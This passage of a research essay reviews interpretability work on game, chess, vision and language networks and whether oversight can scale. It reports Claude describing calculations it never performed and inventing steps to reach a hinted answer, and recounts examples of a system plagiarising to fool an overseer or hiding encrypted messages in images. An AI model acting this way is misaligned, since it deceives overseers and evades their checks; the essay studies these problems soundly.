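The judgments were rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5 percent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 percent. The judges could also sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, reinforcement learning itself was not the main obstacle, and a system that learns from a wide range of material should be easier to interpret than one that plays a single game. The team also said that hard-to-interpret features might persist alongside the interpretable ones even in networks with varied training, in which case current tools would miss important parts of more capable systems.

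### Look-ahead in a chess network

The CoinRun agent had no memory and chose each action from a single frame, so the study left planning largely untested. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a chess network looks ahead internally or just has a very large stock of rules of thumb. They studied the neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the Monte Carlo tree search that normally accompanies it. On its own, the network processes a position once and proposes a move, yet it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

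Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer processes its input as a sequence of items and moves information between them through a mechanism called attention. In a language model the items are tokens, and in Leela they are the 64 squares of the board, so researchers can study what the network stores at a particular square.

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version of it didn't. In each one, the best line of play includes the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. If the network looks ahead, information about the follow-up should influence its choice of the current move.

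They tested this with *activation patching*. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered copy, for example with one piece removed, chosen so that the change mattered a lot to the strong network and little to the weak one. They ran the network on both positions, then ran it on the original again with the activations at one square in one layer replaced by those from the altered copy. If the network became less confident in the correct move, that square must have held information the network needed.

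The team measured confidence in log odds,

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct move. In the tenth layer, overwriting the square where the follow-up move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50 percent down to 13. Overwriting the altered square or the destination of the current move can also have a large effect, as one would expect. Among the 61 remaining squares, even the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would take 50 percent down to 37.

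The team also found part of the route this information takes. One attention value, out of about 1.5 million, often carries information from the follow-up move's square to the current move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that value to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. A probe predicted where the follow-up move would land with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a similar probe on a network with random weights. The patching shows that the network also uses this information.

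This partly supports Filan. The network had learned something like an algorithm, and researchers could find pieces of it. But Jenner and colleagues said they couldn't explain exactly how the look-ahead works. They had also picked puzzles likely to require it, and hadn't tested whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines. Cruz also found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied widely between positions.

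*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead had failed on them or had worked normally and then been overruled. It concludes that learned priors, roughly what the network has learned about which moves tend to be good, can override the look-ahead. In such a case, someone could correctly identify the look-ahead and still predict the wrong move. To meet Filan's standard of knowing what a network will do on any input, researchers would also have to know how the network weighs the result of its look-ahead against everything else it has learned.

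### Plans on a Sokoban board

Studies of agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, test three of Olah's differences together. The player has to get every box onto a target square but can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. The agents are recurrent networks that learned the game by reinforcement learning. They are *model-free*, meaning their designers gave them no separate model of the game in which to try out moves. Before these studies, researchers knew that the agents played better when given extra time before their first move, which suggested planning but didn't prove it.

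Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto that square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When these predictions are drawn as arrows across the board, they form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting.

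To show that the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues rewrote them. A probe associates each answer, such as "left" or "never", with a list of numbers $w$. The researchers added this list to the network's activity $g$ at a chosen square:

$$g' = g + w$$

Researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short route or a long one, and normally took the short one. They then changed a layer of the agent's network, adding "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer. The same method, applied to boxes instead of the player, worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases. Random changes of similar size worked in 4 to 34 percent.

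*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper from FAR.AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tries to explain how a network of this type makes its plans. The researchers didn't need probes, because individual channels already held the plan. A "box right" channel, for example, is active at a square if the player is going to push a box right from there. The researchers could label 75 of the network's 96 channels, and 59 of those held parts of routes.

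The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which the same weights pass back along a dead-end route until it fades and another can take its place. If two routes compete for the same square, their channels suppress each other and the stronger one wins. Repeatedly erasing the memory of the 59 route channels reduced the agent's solve rate by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, and erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3 percent.

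This explanation also let the researchers do things they couldn't have done by trial and error with the agent's behaviour. The network had trained only on boards 10 squares wide, but they got it to solve a level 40 squares wide by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4. They also found a small difference between what the agent had learned and what its training rewarded. The agent lost some reward with every step, but the route channels didn't record how long a route was. It took shorter routes because these were usually the first to connect a box to a target. Knowing this, the researchers could make it take the longer of two routes. The difference was harmless in Sokoban, but Olah hoped audits would find such differences before they did harm.

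On this evidence, Filan's prediction did well. After years of work on GoogLeNet, Olah's team understood only a minority of its neurons well. In Sokoban, a small group labelled most of a network and described its method of planning in ordinary terms. But the Sokoban network is tiny by comparison. It is also easier to study because its activity has the same layout as the board, so researchers can draw a plan and see at once whether it makes sense. Chess has a similar advantage, but computer programming does not, because there is no board on which to draw the plan.

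### Language

An early sign that something would carry over to language came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with their captions. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah described how vision models with different designs and training data kept forming the same features and circuits. He said CLIP's early layers had much in common with those of other vision models, but in its later layers his team found neurons very unlike any they had seen before. One responded to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow", and words for yellow things, such as "lemon".

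By 2025 Olah and Carter were at Anthropic, working on models that mainly process text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using Anthropic's method of building a replacement model, in this case with 30 million features. For each prompt, they graphed which features activated which others as the replacement produced the next word. The graphs describe the replacement, so they offer only hypotheses about the original model. The researchers tested each one by suppressing or adding features in the original.

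For one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the output changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut at the same time.

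The clearest case of planning involved rhyme. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model finished the second line with "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that they had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, expecting it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". Adding "green" at the same point produced a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. Adding these features anywhere except the line break had no effect.

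In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line 70 percent of the time with the word Lindsey and colleagues had added. This is the language version of the Sokoban experiment, and it is more convincing because the researchers had expected the opposite result. The plan was very short, however. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned ahead in the other poems or their method had missed the plans.

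Lindsey and colleagues felt their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also copies attention from the original model without explaining it. When the team asked the model for the opposite of "small", a crucial step appeared to work by changing where the model attended, and the graph couldn't show that step.

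The results are also narrower than those from Sokoban. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* points out that a graph of this kind is valid only for its own prompt, while an explanation in terms of weights applies to every input. Anthropic released the software in 2025 for use on models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*), so others can now look for better methods.

### What replaced the pictures

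Researchers studying these newer systems still follow the plan that Olah's team had for GoogLeNet, looking for meaningful features and then for the circuits that connect them. They have mostly stopped using synthetic pictures. Hilton and colleagues replaced them with frames from a game, and the Sokoban researchers drew activity on the board. Lindsey and colleagues still use the term "feature visualization", but to mean a collection of text passages in which a feature is active.

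Collecting passages that activate a feature is the text equivalent of collecting photographs that activate a neuron, and both can leave it unclear which property of the examples matters. A feature that is active in recipes might respond to food, to instructions or to lists of quantities. Synthetic pictures reduced this problem for images by leaving out most of what the neuron did not respond to.

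Experiments that add or suppress features have filled part of the gap. They show what happens when a neuron fires, whereas a synthetic picture suggests what causes it to fire. The effects may be more useful to know for safety, because they connect a feature to behaviour. But researchers who don't know everything that activates a feature can't be sure when the behaviour will occur.

A critic who doubted in 2019 that pictures of neurons would help anyone understand a language model was largely right, but one who thought the whole approach would fail outside vision was wrong. Olah's complaint about moving goalposts applies to both sides, since counting the later successes as successes for feature visualization would be too generous. Still, Hilton and colleagues took much of their method from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and some of the same people went on to study language models.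 It is impossible to say whether others would have developed similar methods without the work on image classifiers.

### Reasoning models and long-running agents

Language models that reason at length in writing, use software tools, read the results and continue working now come closest to what people in 2019 meant by an agent. They have nearly all the properties on Olah's list, but the experiments above tested only a few of these at a time. The Sokoban agents had memory and made plans but used no language, while Claude 3.5 Haiku used language but its plan covered only one line.

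In one way these agents are easier to follow than a Sokoban network, because much of their memory is readable text they have written. But the text may not match what happens inside the model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, its reply described the standard method of carrying the one.

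Longer reasoning can mislead in more serious ways. When Anthropic gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched features inside the model. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, though the researchers could find no sign that it had. If they supplied a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented intermediate steps that would lead there. The researchers could not have discovered this from the written reasoning alone.

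Checking an agent this way is much harder than checking one answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, and reasoning models write thousands of words. Anthropic said it would need to improve both the method and how people interpret the results, perhaps with help from AI.

Faster analysis wouldn't be enough by itself, because each graph explains the choice of a single token, and an agent may go wrong through a long series of choices that all look reasonable. Explaining every token might still not explain why the agent took a project in a particular direction. A closer equivalent of the Sokoban experiment would be to find an agent's plan for a long task, change it, and see whether hundreds of later actions follow the new plan.

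## Whether more capable networks use concepts people can recognize

Researchers could describe the features they found in chess, Sokoban and language networks in ordinary terms, such as a route for a box or the state of Texas. A much more capable network might use concepts that match no human idea. Researchers could then isolate all its features and still not know what any of them meant. Olah didn't expect this to happen until networks had passed human ability, and he drew a curve to explain why.

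### Olah's curve

The curve, which Hubinger included in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, plots how easy a network is to interpret against how capable it is. It starts high because very simple models are easy to interpret. A linear regression that predicts house prices, for example, is a list of amounts to add for each bedroom or square metre. The curve then drops, climbs to a peak at about human-level performance, and falls again.

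Olah theorized that networks in the valley lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they learn confused ones instead. A network that can't represent dogs properly might rely on a mixture of brown fur, grass and leads. The mixture would be right often enough to be worth learning, but it wouldn't match any concept a person would think of. A more capable network can represent dogs in a way that someone studying it can recognize. Olah guessed that past human level, the concepts would stay crisp but become more and more alien.

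If the curve is right, interpretability should stay useful up to AGI, though perhaps not far past it. Hubinger thought this would still be valuable if takeoff was gradual. He also suspected that the final drop came from assuming that the overseer, the person who judges a system during training or before release, works without help. Christiano had proposed strengthening overseers through amplification, in which people work with many copies of AI helpers. Hubinger thought an amplified overseer might be able to follow concepts that a person alone couldn't.

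As evidence, Hubinger cited Olah's finding that GoogLeNet was easier to interpret than AlexNet, a less accurate network that won the ImageNet contest two years earlier. Olah later described a few more cases in a comment under *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a forum post about the curve. He wrote that a network that reads handwritten digits is easy to understand with no layers between input and output, and very hard to understand with one. Larger convolutional networks for small images are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and GoogLeNet is easier still.

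Olah also wrote that none of this was systematic and that people shouldn't take the curve too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to convey a vague intuition. The extra cases make the trend better supported than it looked in 2019, but they don't isolate the effect of capability, because the weaker networks learned from easier images than AlexNet and GoogLeNet did. Olah suggested that the training data might explain part of the trend, because a harder set of images is more difficult to memorize, so a network may have to learn more general features.

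### Shah's argument from broad training

Shah had described much the same view in August 2019, three months before Hubinger's post. It appeared in *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Shah later wrote in his Alignment Newsletter that he hadn't known Olah's view at the time.

Shah argued that a system could use many features of the world to make predictions, and that one trained on a narrow set of examples can rely on features that work only there. People don't use those features, because they're useless for everything else people do. As the training broadens, those features stop working, and the system has to find ones that are useful in general. Shah expected these to be broadly the ones people use, such as objects, three-dimensional space, causes, and what somebody wants.

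He mentioned that the late layers of image classifiers sometimes contain odd detectors, such as one for "lemon tennis balls". Lemons and tennis balls are both small, yellow and roundish, so a network that only labels photographs may lose little by grouping them together, though a system that also had to cook would lose more.

This was one of Shah's reasons for thinking AI would probably be safe by default, but he called it "a lot sketchier" than his argument from gradual takeoff. He also said that people in AI safety hadn't really debated the idea. His argument concerns how broadly a system is trained, whereas Olah's concerns how capable it is. A narrowly trained system can still be very capable, as with a program that plays chess far better than any person but can do nothing else.

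### Why systems might not stop at human concepts

Robert Long, one of Shah's interviewers, questioned this argument by asking why systems wouldn't go past human features, or find a different set that works even better. Shah thought they would eventually go past them, but would use human concepts first. He would be surprised if ideas like agency were useless to a system ten times as intelligent as people, and he hoped such systems could help people with the more capable ones that came later. Asya Bergal, another interviewer, asked whether there was only one path to better descriptions of the world, and whether it included the human ones. Shah said yes, but admitted that this, too, was an intuition.

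Human concepts suit people's eyes, small working memory and need to explain things to each other. A network that can compare every pixel with patterns from millions of photographs has less need to simplify in the same way, and might perform better with categories that no person could keep in mind.

In his review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Filan agreed that more powerful image classifiers seemed to use concepts closer to human ones, but thought this was weak evidence as long as nobody knew how the networks constructed them. He added that concepts can be easy to understand but hard to find in a network, just as neuroscientists have trouble recovering people's own concepts from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. Sara Haxhia, an independent researcher who took part in the interview with Shah, had raised a similar doubt. She could see how human-like concepts would make a system's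 behaviour easier to predict, but not how they would make the network itself easier to read. Shah replied that techniques like Olah's would get easier to use.

Filan could be right even if the network's concepts are ordinary. Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent three things: a face as (1, 0), a car as (0, 1) and a flower as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron fires for faces and flowers, and the second for cars and flowers, so neither seems to represent a single concept. But the network can still distinguish the three, provided that faces and cars seldom appear together. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Olah later listed it as another possible explanation for his curve, since the networks he found easier to interpret might have had less of it.

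A commenter called Ofer asked where AlphaGo Zero belonged on the curve. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had learned Go entirely by playing against itself and was far better than any human player. Olah said he could "only engage in wild speculation" without studying the network. He assumed that it had concepts human players lacked, but noted that this was true even of ordinary vision models. Studying ImageNet networks had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped that people could understand AlphaGo Zero's concepts with effort. He expected the concepts on the downward slope to be extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them, but to take more and more work to understand.

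On this account, "alien" concepts take a lot of work to learn but aren't incomprehensible. Filan pointed out that this could be tested in Go, where players had had access to very strong open-source programs for a couple of years. Players had learned a great deal from the programs' moves and estimates of who was winning, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside one. He wasn't sure whether this was because few people had tried.

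### Measuring whether people understand a neuron

Olah relied on his own impressions of networks he had studied. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) instead ran an experiment, described in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. During each trial, a participant saw up to nine images that strongly activated one of GoogLeNet's channels and, in most versions, the same number that activated it least. The participant then guessed which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. The examples were either synthetic images made with Olah's method or ordinary photographs. Ten people took part in the main experiment and 23 in a follow-up.

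Participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 64 percent of cases with synthetic images and 84 percent with photographs. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. When they saw only one strongly activating image, their accuracy was 65 percent with a synthetic image and 73 percent with a photograph.

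Some of the results support Olah. The synthetic images helped, and channels that the researchers chose for their clear pictures were not significantly easier to interpret than random ones, so the published examples weren't just unusually clear cases. Experts did no better than lay people. But the synthetic images should have beaten photographs, the simpler alternative, and they did not.

The test slightly favours photographs because the new images were also photographs. It also can't detect the kind of error that synthetic images are meant to prevent. Someone who mistakes a bird detector for a branch detector will usually still pick the right photograph if birds tend to sit on branches. So the result shows that photographs are better for predicting a channel's response to other photographs, but not that people had identified what caused the response.

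### Larger and more accurate vision networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons and channels, and about 76,000 of those answers passed every quality check.

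People scored about 80 percent on all nine networks when the examples were photographs. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the latest designs were slightly harder. Scores tended to fall as the networks' accuracy rose when the examples were synthetic images. Researchers had developed the method for making these images mostly on GoogLeNet, which may explain part of that decline, though Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the main settings for each network. They didn't test the comparison that Olah relied on, because AlexNet wasn't among the nine.

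Even 80 percent overstates how well people understood the neurons, because the new photographs came from the extremes of each neuron's range. The team repeated the test on two networks with less extreme photographs, starting with those from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activation. Accuracy dropped sharply when people were given photographs as examples, and almost to chance when they were given synthetic images. The images that activate a neuron most are evidently a poor guide to how it responds to more typical images, and a network's decisions depend on those responses too.

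In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with software that measures how alike two images look. For a new photograph $q$, let $d(q)$ be its average similarity to the neuron's strongly activating examples, minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If $q^+$ is the photograph that activates the neuron strongly and $q^-$ the one that doesn't, the software picks correctly with probability

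$$p = \sigma\left(\alpha\,[d(q^+) - d(q^-)]\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ is a constant the researchers fitted to a small part of the human data. If both photographs resemble the strong examples equally, $\sigma$ receives zero and $p$ is one half, which is equivalent to guessing. A neuron's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such pairs. Across the original nine networks, the software's average scores had a correlation of 0.98 with people's.

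The software scored more than 70 million neurons and channels in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Olah was right that GoogLeNet is unusually readable, but he had taken this as a sign that better networks would be even more readable, and most were less readable.

One defense of the curve is that superposition made neurons harder to read while the concepts remained clear. A small experiment in the same paper partly supports this. On a ResNet-50 layer whose channels averaged 0.85, a sparse autoencoder's features scored up to 0.92. On a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.91, sparse autoencoders made little difference. At least in those layers, the newer network's features were about as readable as GoogLeNet's once a sparse autoencoder had separated them, which is the situation Filan described. Layers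 with more neurons relative to the rest of their network also tended to score higher, as one would expect if having too few neurons makes them harder to read.

The other defence is that modern classifiers are already capable enough that their concepts are becoming alien to people. This can't explain why a ResNet-50's interpretability score began to fall during training while the network was still a poor classifier. The score rose sharply in the first of 100 passes through the training images, then fell for most of the rest, while accuracy kept improving. The researchers guessed that the network first learned simple detectors, such as one for blue that makes it more likely to answer "fish", and later replaced them with more complicated ones. This doesn't directly test Olah's theory about capacity, because a half-trained large network is not the same as a small one.

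### Recognizable features in broadly trained vision models

The test was also flawed because participants didn't always need the strongly activating examples to choose correctly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it with those examples replaced by photographs from the middle of the activation range, which should tell people almost nothing. Participants still chose correctly 60 percent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 54 percent for a vision transformer, because they could often work out what the neuron didn't respond to and eliminate one of the photographs. In the 2023 study the ResNet had scored 83 percent and the transformer 80, but the transformer's score was 26 points above its baseline and the ResNet's was 23. Small differences between networks in the earlier results therefore mean little.

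Colin and colleagues designed two tests that people can't answer by ruling out options. In one, people click on the part of a new image where they think a feature is active. A click on a spot of average activation scores 50, and a click on the strongest spot scores 100. In the other, people describe the feature in their own words, and software measures how closely their descriptions agree. The team analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. They tested features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, which reduces the problem of superposition.

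They compared two kinds of vision transformer. Two of the networks had learned to classify labelled photographs, and the other four were *foundation models*, which are trained on broad data for general use. All six except ViT-S were about the same size.

| Network | What it learned from | Median click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
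| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B is larger than ViT-S and has more recognizable features, which is consistent with Olah's view, but one pair of networks can't establish a trend. All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, even though they classify images more accurately. Colin and colleagues suggest that such models may do well partly by developing "superhuman" features, which are useful for the task but make little sense to people. That would put them on the right-hand slope of Olah's curve.

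A study of six models found no significant correlation between a model's ability and how interpretable it was. With so few models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. How tightly a feature's activity concentrated in one part of the image was a better predictor of interpretability. DINOv3, whose training encourages this concentration, scored well above DINOv2. This suggests that developers could make features more recognizable by training for it, instead of waiting for a more capable network to develop them.

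The confidence column shows that people felt surest about DINOv2, whose features they located and described worst. A researcher who browses pictures and finds one network clearer than another, as Olah did, could be making the same mistake.

The results also fit poorly with Shah's view. Foundation models learn from much broader data than ImageNet, but in the 2023 study, networks trained on 400 million images were no more readable than networks trained on a million. Broader data did seem to help in CoinRun, where agents trained on more levels had more readable features, but agents trained on only a few hundred levels could memorize them. Broader data may stop helping once it is varied enough to prevent memorization.

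One finding supports part of his argument. Models whose broad sense of similarity resembled people's, with a buffalo closer to a spider than to grass, tended to have more recognizable features, as one would expect if sharing human concepts makes a network easier to understand. But the vision studies don't show that broader training or greater ability leads networks to share human concepts. None of these tests covered the concepts Shah cared about most, such as agency and wanting, which are hard to find in a photograph.

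### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The closest thing to an answer to Ofer's question comes from chess. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts that AlphaZero used and people didn't, and then teach them to some of the world's best players.

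They treated a concept as a list of numbers $v$ that picks out a pattern in the network's activity, and looked for the simplest list that fitted a given set of positions or sequences of moves:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to the constraints that define the concept}$$

The quantity $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in $v$, so minimizing it favours concepts that involve only a few parts of the network. The team defined the constraints using AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search as well as its network, because they wanted concepts that lead to a plan, not just describe a position.

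They then discarded most of the concepts they found. They compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on human games, and kept only new concepts, meaning those with information found only in the activity on AlphaZero's games. They also kept only teachable concepts, which they identified by checking whether another AI system that lacked the concept could learn it from examples and use it to choose better moves. For each remaining concept, they collected chess positions in which it mattered.

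Four top grandmasters tried some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried more. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one position, most players would continue attacking on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues report that the new concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. They suggest that people learn habits about which ideas apply to which positions, and that AlphaZero never acquired those habits.

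This is much what Olah had hoped for, since the concepts were unfamiliar to the best human players but they could learn them with effort. It also provides, for chess, the new knowledge from inside a program that Filan had found missing in Go. But the study had only four players, and comparing their results before and after can't separate what they learned from ordinary practice with that type of puzzle. They also learned from examples of moves, so nobody had to put the concepts into words, and an auditor who needs to know what a network is computing would want more than an intuition for its choices.

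The filtering limits the conclusion more than the number of players does. The team discarded concepts that another AI system couldn't learn, so the study shows that some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge can be taught, but not how much. The discarded concepts may have included the most unfamiliar ones. The search would also have missed any concept that the network doesn't represent as a simple pattern of this kind.

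### Language models

Language models don't seem to follow the left-hand part of the curve. In an exchange quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Nanda doubted that the valley existed for language. Single-layer transformers had turned out to be fairly easy to interpret, and easier than large ones, whereas tiny image networks are very hard to interpret. The post's author wondered whether the tiny transformers were at the simple end of the curve and all the larger models were still in the valley, but Nanda thought the curve had a different shape for language.

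Olah gave a reason in a comment under the post. He thought superposition was the main source of difficulty in language models, because their features tend to be much sparser than those of vision models. Most sentences have nothing to do with Texas, for instance, so a model can store a Texas feature in the same neurons as many other features with little risk of mixing them up. If so, a neuron that looks confused is no evidence of a confused concept, and comparing the neurons of weak and strong language models would be little help in judging whether the curve is right.

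Sparse autoencoders avoid some of these problems, and researchers have used them to find readable features in every major family of language models they have tried. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* is a recent example.

That 2026 paper cites earlier work on the Llama and Qwen families as evidence that readable features appear consistently across different designs. This shows that recognizable features are common in language models, but not whether they become more or less common as models get stronger.

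In a small comparison, *SAIF* (2025), a study of how models follow instructions, found readable features more easily in larger models. It used sparse autoencoders to look for features related to a given instruction. In two models with 8 and 9 billion weights, even the smallest autoencoders worked well. In Gemma-2-2b, which has about 2 billion weights, an autoencoder with some 16,000 features yielded almost nothing readable, but one with 65,000 features worked well. The smaller autoencoder had apparently failed to separate concepts that were present in the model.

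However, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's account of the field, methods that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real language models by 2024 and 2025, and different teams that mapped the same model got different results. Some of the readable features in these maps may therefore come more from the mapping method than from the model.

Nobody seems to have measured how well people can predict the features of increasingly capable language models, as Colin and colleagues did for vision models. Language models would also be hard to place on the curve, because it has a single axis for capability. According to the post about the valley, even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was already superhuman in some respects. It was plainly worse than people in others, so the peak might come at a different point for each subject. Researchers have looked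 for the curve's climb towards human level only in vision, from GoogLeNet onwards, and didn't find it. They have directly tested the region beyond human level only in chess. Both parts of the curve remain guesses for systems with broad abilities near or above those of people.

Testing the far end of the curve in language models is also difficult because a confused concept and an alien one can both look to a person like a feature that is active in unrelated passages. In chess, Schut and colleagues could tell them apart by checking whether a concept helped another player choose better moves. Most of what a language model does has no such measure of success, so a researcher who finds an unreadable feature may not know whether it reflects a confused concept or a better understanding than people have.

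## Whether human effort can keep up as networks grow

Even if people can recognize the meaning of every feature in a network, someone still has to find all the features and work out how they combine. Olah's team spent years on GoogLeNet and still understood only a minority of its neurons well. An AGI would probably be thousands of times larger, and critics doubted that people could ever finish the job. Some also doubted that people could follow the reasoning of a system that knew more than they did, even with every part labelled. This worry goes back to at least 2016, the year before *Feature Visualization* appeared.

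### Informed oversight

Jessica Taylor of MIRI (writing as jessicat, 2016) described the problem in *Informed oversight* using two agents. An overseer, B, rewards a less intelligent system, A, for its work. A tries to maximize that reward, which can differ from how good the work really is by B's standards. This is harmless as long as A can't predict where B's judgments are wrong. If it can, it will get more reward by producing work that B overrates.

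Later that year, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues gave an example of cheating that is easier to do than to detect. Suppose a system writes novels, and its honest attempts deserve 5 points out of 10 and get 5. A disguised copy of somebody else's novel deserves 0 but looks like a 9, so the system earns more by copying. The overseer may be much smarter than the system and still miss the copying, because the system knows which book it copied and the overseer might have to search a whole library to find out.

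Their other, more artificial example is a system that draws pictures of cats and may be hiding messages in the last digits of the pixel values, which would normally be random. If it encrypts the messages, even a more intelligent overseer can't tell them from noise by studying the pictures. But someone who could read the system's internal workings might notice the encryption. Taylor and colleagues therefore thought transparency could help, since it would let an overseer judge a system's reasons as well as its output.

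They reviewed available methods, including early ones for visualizing image classifiers. They called more transparent systems "a good first step" but wrote that nobody had yet dealt with systems capable enough to manipulate their supervisors or get around them. This is one of the few doubts about such research written down in 2016. It was fair, because a person can usually check a classifier's answer by looking at the photograph, while informed oversight concerns work that the overseer can't check so easily.

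Taylor and colleagues also discussed Christiano's idea that the system could produce a report along with its work, such as a list of the books a novel draws on. Someone has to decide what the report should cover, though, and the system may cheat in a way that nobody thought of. Inspecting the network directly avoids relying on the system's report, but then people have to find the relevant part of the network themselves.

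### Christiano's answer

In February 2018, Christiano listed transparency as one of three ways to keep a system from failing catastrophically, and gave *Feature Visualization* as an example. He thought transparency would be hard to use on systems much smarter than people, because deeply understanding what a model is thinking "probably requires being much smarter than it". If so, people without help could deeply understand only systems much less intelligent than themselves.

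He proposed amplification as a solution. Training starts with a system weaker than a person, so a person can oversee it. Once the system is about as capable as the person, several copies of it help the person oversee the next round. One copy might explain what a group of neurons does, while another looks for inputs that contradict the explanation. Copies of the improved system then help with the following round. Together, the person and the copies are meant to always stay smarter than the single system they are overseeing.

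Christiano concluded that transparency research on models doing tasks within human abilities could stay relevant as AI improved. People would develop the methods on networks they could understand, then teach those methods to assistants. This is probably the best argument anyone made at the time that work on image classifiers might help with much more capable systems.

The plan assumes that people can divide up the work of understanding a network. Ten copies of an assistant can inspect ten times as many neurons as one, but if the explanation requires an idea that none of them has, adding copies may not help. The plan also assumes that the assistants are trustworthy, since a flaw in one round could make the next round's overseer worse.

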